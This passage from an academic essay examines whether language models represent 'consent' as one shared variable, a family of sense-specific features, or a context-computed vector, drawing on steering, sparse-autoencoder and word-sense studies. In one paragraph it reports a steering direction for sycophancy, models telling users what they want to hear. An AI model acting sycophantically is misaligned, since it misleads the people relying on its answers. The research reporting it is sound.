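Consent also supports similar inferences in different domains. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes Hurd's remark that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". If consent is missing, one can often infer that somebody has been wronged and may be angry, complain or demand an apology. All these inferences help a model predict text.

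Suppose there are K domains and m such inferences. A model with a separate variable for each domain has to learn K × m links, while a model with a shared variable needs K links to set the variable and m to use it. For four domains and ten inferences, that is 40 links with separate variables and 14 with a shared one.

A single variable for consent would help mainly in training, because what a model learned from many stories about sexual consent would immediately apply to the much rarer texts about subletting. The benefit for storage is smaller. A neuron has one weight for each dimension of the activation whether it reads along one direction or along the sum of four, and a large model has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

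The saving is limited to inferences that the domains share. The inference that acting without consent wrongs someone holds for sex and for most medical treatment, but not for emergencies in which the patient cannot decide. It can also fail in data protection, where an organisation may have another legal ground for using the data. It fails altogether in contract formation, because someone who turns down an offer has no contract and has not been wronged. A model with only a shared variable would make mistakes in these cases, so the efficiency argument supports a shared variable with corrections for each domain.

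### The experiment on moral foundations

The best experimental support for this view concerns other moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, the five parts of morality in Moral Foundations Theory. Consent is not one of the five, but each of them also covers many situations. If one direction can represent Care on a bus, at work and online, one direction might represent consent in a clinic and on a website.

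The researchers used seven pairs of open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a model trained further to follow instructions. For each moral foundation, the researchers assembled about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a woman muttering that a passenger's clothes look ridiculous. Some scenarios came from a published collection, and GPT-5-mini wrote the rest, which human experts reviewed. A control set described breaches of social norms that are not moral violations.

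They then computed a difference in means at every layer:

v_raw = (1/|A|) Σ hᵢ − (1/|B|) Σ hⱼ,  v = v_raw / ‖v_raw‖

The first sum is over the scenarios in A, which all concern one foundation, and the second is over the scenarios in B, which in this case is the control set. Each h is the activation at the last token of a scenario. The second equation scales the result to length 1.

Yu and colleagues tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that had not been used to build the vectors. They projected each post's activation onto v and compared the scores for each foundation with those for the social-norm baseline. They measured the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, in units of the spread within the groups. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the two groups differed in the expected direction at the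 best layer, by distances of 0.16 to 0.71. The directions are therefore present in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

The team also steered the models by adding or subtracting v at the last token of a prompt, at up to 20 per cent of the typical length of an activation. They measured the effect using the matching foundation's questions from a questionnaire about moral views. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted almost in proportion to the strength of steering. The exceptions were Care and Authority in one instruction-trained model, Qwen3-30B. Steering had little effect on general ability, as scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked.

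A vector that contrasts Care with Authority also affected answers to a questionnaire from a different theory of values. The answers shifted in the predicted direction in 76 per cent of 84 cases, which fits the view that later layers use one variable for several purposes. But only 4 of 14 models showed the predicted shift when asked about their political views.

The researchers took the ten sparse-autoencoder features whose directions were closest to each vector, added those directions together and steered with the sum. This had a stronger effect than the original vector in 17 of 20 combinations across four models, so in those cases the original vector was not the most effective single direction. However, in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the MMLU score fell by up to 3.45 points with the summed features, compared with only 0.6 with the original vector.

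### Weak separation and mixed parts

The separation on Reddit posts was weak. Yu and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen post about a foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post. Guessing gives 0.5. In the base models, every AUC was above 0.55, but the medians ranged only from 0.562 for Loyalty to 0.611 for Authority. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the two groups would overlap by about 90 per cent at the median distance for Loyalty, 0.24. Even these figures come from the layer that the team chose for each model and foundation because it had the greatest separation.

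The test was hard because Reddit posts read very differently from one-sentence scenarios, and the last token of a post may carry little information about its moral content. The low AUC therefore does not rule out a cleaner variable. Still, it shows that "significant separation in all 35 cases" falls far short of the tracking condition, which requires z to be reliable in each domain.

The steering results are stronger evidence, because they involve changes to the model's output. But the near-linear response is weaker support than it seems, because almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough range, and Yu and colleagues again selected the best layer for each case. The count of 68 also covers only each vector's effect on its own foundation, so it does not show that the Care vector leaves answers about Fairness unchanged.

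A more basic problem is that a mean over many scenarios always yields one vector, whether or not the scenarios have anything in common. Let δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and δ₄ be the shifts that consent produces in the activations in our four domains. With equal numbers of texts from each, the difference in means is

v_raw = (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄) / 4

Suppose the four shifts have the same length and are at right angles to one another, so that none has a component along any other. The cosine between v and each shift is still 1/√4 = 0.5. Texts from every domain would score higher along v when someone consents, and steering along v would push each domain's own variable at half strength. An experimenter could therefore find one vector that separates consent from its absence and steers the model in all four domains, even if the model has no common variable for consent.

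Care seems to be a mixture of this kind. Yu and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Care divides into features for physical suffering and emotional distress. This example is doubtful, because the feature they cite for emotional distress is labelled "organisational management" in their table. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they list separate Care features for bullying, compassion and natural disasters. The scenarios were mixed too, as one batch was written under instructions to include emotional harm and exclude physical harm.

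Mixed examples can make a direction less useful. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes cases where a few prompt pairs pointed away from the others and diluted the concept in the average direction. Based on a pilot test, however, filtering out such pairs was recommended for only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) treats activations as a set of clusters and adapts how it shifts them to each input. This worked better than the standard methods, which shift every input in the same way.

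A model can also represent two domains in nearly the same way. In all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models, Loyalty and Authority were hard to tell apart, with distances of only 0.06 to 0.27, although the theory counts them as separate foundations. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. Medical and sexual consent might be as close together as Loyalty and Authority, though a small distance could also mean that the method missed the difference. Comparing the domains of consent in pairs would be more informative than averaging over all of them. The consent features on public dashboards can't replace this comparison, because their number may depend on the tool.

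### Could a shared component still do the work?

Defenders of the single-variable view can accept that the domains differ. They can write each shift as

δₖ = c + rₖ

where c is the component common to all domains and rₖ is specific to domain k. Averaging keeps c intact and shrinks the specific parts where they point in different directions, so a difference in means would be a sensible way to find c. Later layers could use c to infer that someone has been wronged, and rₖ to work out whether a withdrawal takes effect at once. Features for different kinds of suffering would then be no objection to a shared variable for Care.

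This reply is also consistent with the finding of Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, that context moves different concepts in different directions. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about, for example, feelings or typical situations. The leading direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance in the resulting shifts. They consider steering with a single vector a useful approximation that discards meaningful structure. A defender of the single-variable view can agree, as long as the model doesn't rely on the discarded structure to decide whether someone consented.

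*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that language models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain. Steering along the domain-specific directions improved truthfulness by 0.05 on average on the paper's measure, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. One domain-specific direction, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reduced it even more. The paper concludes that a general direction may be enough for monitoring, but that reliable steering seems to need domain-specific ones.

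The result concerns truth rather than consent, and the effects were small, but it counts against assuming that what the domains share must also drive behaviour. To test this for consent, one could estimate c from hospital forms, leases and cookie banners, remove it from the activations for a story about an unwanted kiss, and see whether the model still predicts a complaint. If it does, the model can make that inference without c.

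## The view that each sense of consent has its own feature

Dictionaries list numbered senses for ambiguous words, and readers use the sentence to choose among them. Kilgarriff (2008), in *I don't believe in word senses*, recounts how, once machine-readable dictionaries became available, language processing researchers wrote programs that took a dictionary's list of senses for a word and picked the one that fitted a given sentence. According to the family view, a language model contains a similar list, in the form of a small set of variables for consent, roughly one for each sense, and the context determines which of them is active.

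### Several senses in one vector

Older systems gave each word a single vector, which can still contain traces of several senses. The weighted average described earlier for word2vec comes from Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They assume that every short stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector t, and that a word w with vector v(w) appears there with a probability proportional to exp(t · v(w)), so words whose vectors point towards t are more likely. These assumptions imply that a word's vector is roughly a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it.

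If 30 per cent of the passages that contain "consent" use it in the medical sense, the average of those passages has a weight of 30 per cent in the overall average. A linear transformation preserves these weights, so the weight of each sense in the formula is its share of the passages. The vector for each sense is the one that sense would have if it were a separate word.

To check the formula, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words. They picked two words at random, replaced every occurrence of either with one made-up word, and trained a vector for it. Across 1,000 such pairs, vectors trained with GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, had an average cosine of 0.91 with the vectors the formula predicted, where 1 means the same direction. For real ambiguous words, they built sense vectors from the definitions and examples in WordNet, a database of English word senses. The fit was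 looser, with an average cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 between a word's vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors.

Common senses dominate such an average. The shares in this table are invented, and we assume that all four sense vectors have length 1.

| Sense | Invented share | Cosine with the average if the senses are at right angles | Cosine with the average if they are at 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
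| Data protection | 50% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Medicine | 30% | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Sex | 18% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Contract | 2% | 0.03 | 0.62 |

If the senses are at right angles to each other, the average has length √(0.50² + 0.30² + 0.18² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.61, and its cosine with each sense is that sense's share divided by 0.61, or about 0.03 for the contract sense. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.06 in the 300 dimensions that Arora and colleagues used, so the contract sense would be indistinguishable from a sense that the word doesn't have.

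The formula also allows senses that are not at right angles, as Svozil points out, and this is more realistic for "consent". If the senses are 60 degrees apart, the cosine for the contract sense rises to 0.62. But nearly all of that comes from the contract sense's overlap with the other three, since the cosine would still be 0.60 if nobody had ever used the word for contracts.

Arora and colleagues also recovered senses from finished word vectors. Their method, sparse coding, rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They used about 2,000 directions and at most five for each word. For "tie", one direction was close to "trousers" and "blouse", another to "scoreline" and "goalless", and a third to "wires" and "cables". The fifth was mistakenly about opera singers, and such mistakes were common in the last direction or two.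 Allowing more than five often added noise, because the extra coefficients were as small as the one for our contract sense. The directions were also too coarse to match WordNet, which has far more than 2,000 senses. One direction for legal text might have covered both sexual offences and contracts.

### Variables that depend on the context

The average describes a vector that is the same in every text. A transformer can do better, because its layers build a different vector for each occurrence of the word. On the family view, the activation at some layer is approximately

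h ≈ g + z₁·u₁ + z₂·u₂ + … + z_K·u_K

where K is small, each u is a fixed direction of length 1 for one sense, and each z is a number that the model computes from the context. The vector g contains everything else, such as spelling, grammar and tone.

In the surgical form, the medical z should be high and the others close to zero. If the patient refuses, the medical z should be low as well. Later layers must also use the variables separately, so that changing the medical one alters the model's predictions about the operation but not about cookies. Finally, the list of variables must be complete, so a text about consent to an extradition should fit one of the existing variables or a mixture of them. Otherwise, one could add a variable for every sentence that didn't fit, and no evidence could count against the view.

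Two of the variables can be active at once, as they should be when a volunteer consents both to a clinical trial and to the use of her health data. Their directions can also be less than 90 degrees apart. If the cosine between two directions is ρ, adding an amount s along one changes the reading along the other by ρ·s. At ρ = 0.04, about the chance level for GPT-2, the senses are practically independent. At 0.5, a change along the medical consent direction changes the reading for data-protection consent by half as much, and at 1 the two are the same variable.

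Any value of ρ below 1 is compatible with the family view. Which part of the directions the model uses matters more. Suppose again that each domain's shift is a common part c plus a specific part rₖ. On the single-variable view, the model uses c to decide whether someone has consented, whereas on the family view the specific parts must also affect its conclusions.

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built a model in which a version of the family view is true by design. Each word has 16 vectors that are the same in every text. A transformer uses the text only to compute weights, and the output at each position is a weighted sum of the vectors of the words so far. The model has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer, and it predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million. In a shorter training run with a smaller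 model, increasing the number of vectors per word from one to 16 reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 38.6 to 26.0.

So a fixed list of vectors for each word can be enough to predict text well, at least in small models. But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the learned vectors are not classic word senses. For "science", one vector is associated with "fiction" and "denial", another with "replication" and "citation", and a third with "settled". For "consent", such a model might have one vector for "consent form" and another for "consent decree" without separating medical from sexual consent. Ordinary transformers have no built-in list, so the only way to tell whether they have learned one is to examine their activations.

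### The most active feature in 1,112 pairs of sentences

Minegishi and colleagues tested this with PS-Eval, their set of 1,112 sentence pairs. The pairs come from Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. The shared word has the same meaning in both sentences in 556 pairs and different meanings in the other 556. The team kept only words that are a single token in GPT-2 small.

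They put each sentence into a fixed template, ran the model and recorded the activation at the target word, normally in the fourth layer. A sparse autoencoder then broke the activation down into features. By default it had an expansion ratio of 32, meaning 32 features for each of the 768 dimensions, or 24,576 in all. For each pair, the team noted whether the most active feature was the same in both sentences. This gives four possible outcomes:

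| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same most active feature | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Different most active features | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Two of their measures matter most for the family view:

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs in which the most active feature changes. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs in which the most active feature stays the same. If each sense had its own feature, and that feature were always the most active one, both measures would be 1.

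In the successful "space" example, the features for the two senses favoured largely different tokens. To find which tokens a feature directly makes more likely, the team multiplied its direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token scores. For the sentence about astronauts, the top tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the one about the gap between somebody's teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", though "shuttle" also appeared further down the list.

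Accuracy, the share of all pairs that fall in the TP or TN cell, was modest, since guessing would give 0.5. In the fourth layer, it rose from 0.60 at an expansion ratio of 8 to 0.67 at a ratio of 64, then levelled off, with 0.66 at 128. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that there is a best dictionary size for practical use, but in the sixth layer accuracy was still rising slightly at 128.

They also compared three rules for deciding which features are active. ReLU, the standard rule, sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU also removes small positive values, and TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest. Researchers introduced the newer rules to get more accurate copies of the activations from fewer active features, but ReLU did best on PS-Eval. In the fourth layer, its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of same-feature pairs that have the same meaning), was 0.76,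 compared with 0.67 for the better of two JumpReLU settings and 0.66 for the best TopK setting.

A baseline for these F1 scores is 0.67, which an autoencoder would get if its most active feature never changed (a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5). The better JumpReLU setting almost matched this case, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500. Its most active feature therefore stayed the same in about 99 per cent of pairs, whether or not the word's meaning differed.

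Minegishi and colleagues also tested three autoencoders that other researchers had published. We can restate the results as the share of pairs in which the most active feature changed:

| Language model | Changed when the meaning was the same | Changed when the meanings differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 38% |
| Pythia 70M | 28% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26% | 30% |

In GPT-2 small, the most active feature changed in 38 per cent of the different-meaning pairs and stayed the same in the other 62 per cent. It changed in only 6 per cent of the same-meaning pairs, so it carries some information about the sense. For Pythia and Gemma, the two rates of change hardly differ. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that autoencoders need tuning for each model, so the low scores may reflect the autoencoders rather than the models.

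### Two warnings about the test

Minegishi and colleagues advise against interpreting specificity on its own, because an autoencoder that activated its features at random would also score highly on it. With 24,576 features, the two sentences of a pair would almost never have the same most active feature, so specificity would be nearly 1, the highest possible value. Recall would be close to zero and accuracy only 0.5.

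This affects one of their findings. Autoencoders trained on attention output had much higher specificity than those trained on the residual stream or MLP output, and the team concludes that attention helps to distinguish senses. This is plausible because attention is how a word's representation takes in context. But the autoencoders trained on attention output also had a lower F1 score, and an autoencoder with less stable features would show the same pattern.

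The second warning is that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. Their example of "ball" illustrates this. For a sentence about a formal dance, the feature's top tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". The team takes "park", also on the list, as a sign of a social gathering, but it seems more likely to come from "ballpark".

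PS-Eval can also miss sense features that exist. In the example from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature at "growing" responded to the word itself, and the others were much weaker. If " consent" had a strong feature for the word and a weaker one for each sense, the test would count every different-meaning pair as a failure even though the family view was true. Minegishi and colleagues suggest comparing the whole distribution of active features instead of only the strongest one.

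### Separating cookies from cookies

More recent work shows that an ordinary autoencoder can merge senses that another separates. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a second, smaller autoencoder to rebuild the first one's feature directions, and penalised the first when its directions were easy to rebuild. The penalty pushes the first autoencoder towards features that are not blends of a few common parts.

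In Gemma-2-9B, the ordinary autoencoder had one feature for "cookies" in both recipes and browsers. With the penalty, the autoencoder had one feature for baking and two for web privacy. It also had a separate feature for Adobe Flash, a rare sense of "flash" that the ordinary autoencoder had merged with sudden events. The closest case to "consent" is "let" in GPT-2 large. The ordinary autoencoder had one feature for suggestions, changes of topic and permission, and adding the penalty produced a separate feature for each.

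These examples support the family view, because separate directions for the senses could hardly help rebuild activations that did not differ by sense. But Levinson looked specifically for features that had split, and a language model wrote the descriptions. On an automatic test of such descriptions, the average score rose only from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The penalty also rewards separation itself, and Levinson found that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when they share real structure. This is a particular risk for related senses. The number of features can also depend on the tool, as the two features for web cookies illustrate.

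### How many senses does a word have?

The main objection to the family view is that the senses of "consent" are more closely related than those of words like "space". Most uses of "consent" involve permission, while outer space and a gap between teeth have little in common. A model could therefore separate the senses of "space" and still represent medical and sexual consent with one variable.

PS-Eval cannot settle this, because it takes its pairs from *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018), which leaves out close senses. WordNet lists more than 40 senses for the verb "run", many of them hard to tell apart, so *WiC* removed pairs whose senses were direct neighbours in WordNet or belonged to the same one of its 44 broad categories. Human judges agreed with the dictionary labels on 80 per cent of the remaining pairs, but on only 57 per cent of a sample of the removed pairs, which is not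 far above guessing. The different uses of "consent" may well be more like the removed pairs than the ones PS-Eval uses.

Dictionaries also disagree about how many senses a word has. Kilgarriff compared four dictionaries for learners of English and found that they divided some words differently, such as "beans", which people plant in rows or cook in salted water. He argues that editors group examples of a word's use to suit their own purposes, and that a word has no senses apart from some purpose. A dictionary for lawyers might list four senses of consent where a pocket dictionary lists one.

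Kilgarriff also describes a distinction, due to the linguist Alan Cruse, between contexts that select a meaning and contexts that only modulate it. "The rabbit climbed up the bank" selects one meaning of "bank". Oiling a bike and drying it off draw attention to different parts of the bike, but "bike" means the same thing in both cases. The family view requires context to select a meaning of "consent". But a single use of the word can cover both a biopsy and the storage of scans, which suggests that context only modulates its meaning. Kilgarriff warns, however, that such tests rarely help where intuitions are unclear, and that a clever enough investigator can often construct a sentence that passes.

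Language models have similar trouble deciding how many senses a word has. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) asked six open models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Listing the possible senses in the prompt raised average accuracy from 74.9 to 81.0 per cent on a set with broad sense distinctions, and from 67.7 to 71.9 per cent with finer distinctions. Many errors came from dividing senses too finely. In one example, the human label treats two uses of "club" as the same sense, an organised group, but a model distinguished a social club from a body that makes administrative decisions.

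Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the list of senses also gives the models information about the word, so the gain does not come only from showing them where to separate one sense from another. The experiment also measured the models' answers rather than their activations. Still, it makes it less likely that a model uses one fixed list of senses for every question.

A defender of the family view can reply that the model's list of senses need not match any dictionary's. Its senses would be whatever distinctions helped the model predict text. They might follow the four domains, or the difference between a state of mind, an expression and a legal status. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the requirement of a complete list more important. Researchers would have to find the variables in one set of texts and then check that they suffice for new texts, such as ones about consent to an extradition.

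### Senses as branches of a tree

Another reply is that the number of senses depends on the level of detail. A model could have a general feature for consent, with more specific features below it for medicine, sex, contract and data protection, and perhaps even more specific ones for surgery and clinical trials. Dictionaries that list different numbers of senses would then be describing the same hierarchy at different levels.

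Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built an autoencoder with this structure. They start from earlier evidence that models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a difference, so that

corgi = dog + (what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs)

Each general feature in the autoencoder, called a parent, has its own small set of specific features, called children, which can be active only if the parent is. For example, an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B learned a parent for marriage with children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. It also reconstructed activations more accurately than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level features.

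For "consent", the parent would correspond to the common part c and the children to the specific parts rₖ. The closeness of the senses would then not count against the view, because they would share a parent. But the researchers built the hierarchy into the autoencoder, so finding parents and children does not by itself show that the language model uses them. Also, divorce and engagement are different concepts within one topic, not senses of a single word.

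The design also allows each parent only one active child at a time. Muchane and colleagues chose this rule for categories such as dog breeds, where one animal normally belongs to one breed. But the volunteer in the clinical trial gives two kinds of consent, sometimes with one signature, so a tree for consent would have to allow several active children at once.

A general feature for consent also cannot determine whether a change of mind has any effect. The woman who bought a festival ticket can withdraw her consent to marketing emails but not her acceptance of the contract. On the family view, the model distinguishes the two cases with a separate variable for each sense. The model might instead work out the answer from words such as "ticket" and "marketing", without a variable for either sense.

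## The view that the meaning is computed from each context

If a model can work out from words such as "ticket" and "marketing" whether a change of mind has any effect, it may not need a list of senses for "consent" at all. According to the context-function view, this is the normal case. The model has learned a procedure that turns a word and its context into a vector:

h = F(w, c, ℓ)

where w is the word, c the text before it and ℓ the layer. (How much h changes from one layer to the next is something researchers can measure.) For " consent" at, say, layer 10, each text gives one point in the space of activations, and a large collection of texts gives a cloud of points. Hospital forms resemble one another, so their points should lie close together, as should those of cookie banners. On this view, a sense is just a dense region of the cloud, much as a town is a place where many houses stand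 close together. A use of the word can also fall in open country, and the model handles it with the same procedure.

### What the view adds to the formula

In every transformer, a word's vector h is a function of the word, its context and the layer. The family view's equation, h ≈ g + z₁·u₁ + … + z_K·u_K, also describes such a function, because the context determines g and every z. Even a model with a single variable for consent has to compute that variable's value from the text. A vector that changes with the context therefore doesn't favor the context-function view over the others.

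The view becomes a real claim if it adds that no short list of senses predicts the model's behaviour as well as the full vector does. To test this, one could take a list of K senses and, for each text, keep the part of the vector that has nothing to do with consent (the g in the equation) but replace the rest with the closest mixture of the K sense directions. Call the result h_K. One would then run the rest of the model from h and from h_K and compare its answers to questions about consent, such as what the person agreed to and whether they can still withdraw:

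loss(K) = average over texts of D( P(answer | h), P(answer | h_K) )

Here P gives the probability of each answer, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the family view is correct, the loss should be close to zero when K is four or perhaps ten, even on texts not used to choose the directions. If the context-function view is correct, the loss should shrink slowly as K grows, and no short list of directions should bring it near zero.

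The hard part is deciding what belongs in g. If g includes too much, the family view succeeds by default, because g then contains the details that the list of senses leaves out. If it includes too little, the view fails because of differences in grammar and tone.

Existing tests of whether a model can identify a word's sense can't show whether any list of senses is enough, because they have to commit to a particular list, as *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) points out. The manual adds that the evidence that models separate senses by context is usually indirect, coming from probes or from better scores on related tasks. A program can't simply extract the list from examples of a word's use either, because that task, called word sense induction, is still unsolved (*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, 2026).

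### A worked example with two dimensions

A small calculation shows how attention can place a word between two senses. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, the first for medical matters and the second for data protection, and that the lookup vector for " consent" is (1, 1). The model reads three sentences:

- "The surgeon asked for her consent."
- "The website may store cookies only with her consent."
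- "To share her scan with an insurer, the clinic needs her consent."

(The third sentence is a little stilted because "scan" and "insurer" have to come before "consent" for attention to use them.)

A single attention head compares the query of " consent" with the key of each word. Suppose the match scores are 2 for "surgeon", "cookies" and "scan", 1 for "insurer", 0 for " consent" itself, and low enough to ignore for all other words. To turn scores into weights, the head raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. In the first sentence, the weight of "surgeon" is e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88. Suppose also that "surgeon" and "scan" contribute the value (4, 0), "cookies" and "insurer" contribute (0, 4), and " consent" contributes nothing.

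| Words that matter | Weights | Attention adds | New vector | Angle from the medical axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | 0.88 | (3.52, 0) | (4.52, 1) | 12° |
| cookies | 0.88 | (0, 3.52) | (1, 4.52) | 78° |
| scan, insurer | 0.67, 0.24 | (2.66, 0.98) | (3.66, 1.98) | 28° |

The third vector lies between the other two, closer to the medical one. If the score for "insurer" rose from 1 to 2, the angle would become 45 degrees. Other words and scores could produce any angle in between, so the mechanism doesn't require the model to choose one sense.

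The family view can accommodate this mixed case because it allows two variables to be active at once. The third vector is a medical value of 3.66 and a data-protection value of 1.98. The case counts only against a strict dictionary, in which every use has exactly one sense. A context would count against the family view if it moved the vector in a direction that no mixture of the listed senses can reach. Suppose the sentence "If she refuses, she will lose her insurance" came before the third sentence. This could greatly affect whether her consent is free, but neither of our two dimensions represents it. We could add a third dimension for the consequences of refusing, then a fourth for something else. The two views differ on whether we would soon run out of dimensions to add.

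### Clusters and the gaps between them

Several studies have looked at the clouds of points for real words in BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. Unlike the models discussed so far, BERT can use the text on both sides of a word. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) reports that some senses formed clearly separable clusters and that, within the larger clusters, single senses were mostly spread over regions of their own. This is roughly as expected if senses are dense regions, but a model with a variable for each sense would produce clusters too.

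The word "newspaper" gives a better example of a use that falls between senses. It can refer to a company, a physical object or the information printed in it. When *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) grouped BERT's vectors, uses that referred to the company and the object fell into separate clusters, but uses that referred to the information were split between the two. A list of three separate senses would describe these vectors badly. Still, the split came from applying a clustering method to a few sample sentences, and it doesn't show that the model treats information as half company and half object.

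There is also evidence that some positions in the space don't correspond to any meaning. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) found regions that correspond to distinct senses, but also "voids" that correspond to no intelligible sense. A vector halfway between medical and data-protection consent might therefore mean something in between or nothing at all, and one has to check what the model does with it to find out.

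Some newer designs store more than one vector for each token. The model in *MoVE* (2026) stores several value vectors and mixes them according to the context. For "bank" in long contexts, the mixtures differed by 0.1040 between meanings and by 0.0513 between sentences with the same meaning. For "cold", which can describe a temperature or a person, the difference between meanings was only marginally larger than the difference within one, however long the context. The model therefore barely separated these related senses, even though its design allowed it to. "Consent" is more like "cold" than "bank" because its senses are related, but the overlap between the mixtures for "cold" would also be consistent with a single variable shared by both senses.

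### A fixed start and an open-ended result

*Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) presents the philosophical position closest to the context-function view. This position combines parts of two theories that philosophers usually treat as rivals.

Contextualists hold that what any word contributes to a sentence depends on the occasion. If someone paints a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" can be true when a photographer needs something green and false when a botanist asks about the species. Semantic minimalists reply that a sentence's words and grammar determine its literal meaning, even if speakers usually use the sentence to communicate something else. A minimalist could say that "She consented" has the same literal meaning in a clinic and on a website, and that listeners infer the rest.

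Grindrod sides with the contextualists on the extent of context-sensitivity. Some words, such as "I" and "this", need a context before they refer to anything. But attention changes the vector of every word, whether or not anything in its lookup vector requires a change. The architecture doesn't limit which parts of the context can affect the vector, and only training determines which ones do.

Radical contextualists go further, claiming that stored word meanings are the wrong kind of thing to be part of a sentence's content. Meaning eliminativism, an even more extreme position, holds that people store no word meanings and rely instead on memories of past uses and general knowledge. On this point, Grindrod thinks transformers are closer to minimalism. Attention turns vectors into vectors, so it needs a vector to start from, and the lookup vector has the same number of dimensions as the result.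 The lookup vector also seems to carry meaning. In one version of BERT, the nearest neighbours of the lookup vector for "horse" are "horses", "dog", "cattle" and "cow". Researchers in another study he cites used word2vec vectors as a transformer's lookup vectors and lost no accuracy on a document classification task.

But minimalists also want fixed meanings for whole sentences, which are hard to find in a transformer. The vectors for "Birds fly" change if the previous sentence is "London is the capital of England", although the literal meaning of "Birds fly" stays the same.

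Grindrod argues that transformers combine two rival theories of polysemy in the same way. These are core-meaning theories and continuity theories. In continuity theories, a word's possible meanings fill a region of a continuous space, with no limit to their number and no need for a core. Transformers combine the two because they modify a fixed vector and the results can fall anywhere in a region. As evidence for the continuous part, he cites *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (2020), which found that the distances between a word's senses in BERT correlate with people's judgments of how related the senses are.

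The combined theory has an obvious problem: it treats unrelated meanings in the same way as related ones. The nearest neighbours of BERT's lookup vector for "rock" include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff" but also "pop" and "punk". A core meaning halfway between geology and music makes little sense. Grindrod acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and suggests that a vector might somehow encode that its word is ambiguous. Researchers have trained a probe that detects ambiguity from a single vector with high accuracy, but they used older static vectors, and it is not known whether the result holds for a transformer's lookup vectors.

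We think the problem also limits what the theory can tell us about "consent". A fixed starting vector is no more proof of a shared core for "consent" than it is for "bank", and a transformer that had learned exactly four variables for consent would have one too. The theory also assumes that language models do interpret sentences and that the resulting vectors are where they do it. (For readers who doubt this, he suggests treating the models as scientific models of an interpreter, which can at least show that a way of handling meaning is possible.)

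### What the starting vectors contain

Under meaning eliminativism, the most extreme form of the context-function view, a transformer's lookup vector would identify a token but contain no information about its meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT. They sorted the lookup vectors of all 50,265 tokens into 200 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the cluster whose average is nearest.

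They discounted 74 of the clusters, which contained mostly symbols or word fragments, or had only a few tokens. Other clusters grouped words by capital letters, part of speech or endings such as "-ing". But they listed 67 clusters as clear examples of grouping by meaning, including clothing, family relations, body parts and countries. One contains "massacre", "violence", "terrorism" and "harassment".

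Because it is easy to see a theme in almost any list of words, they added a statistical test. Psychologists have asked people to rate thousands of words for pleasantness, concreteness, resemblance between sound and meaning, how taboo they are, and the age at which people learn them. Grindrod and Grindrod checked whether the ratings within a cluster differed from those in the vocabulary as a whole. For m rated words, divided into eight bands of pleasantness with C₁ to C₈ words in each, the probability of drawing exactly these numbers at random is

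P = m! / (C₁! · C₂! · … · C₈!) × p₁^C₁ · p₂^C₂ · … · p₈^C₈

where each p is the share of all rated words in that band. One cluster, with words such as "horrible" and "disgusting", had 340 rated words. About 79 per cent of them fell in the three least pleasant bands, compared with 18 per cent of all rated words. The natural logarithm of P was about −355, far below anything in 100,000 random draws of the same size.

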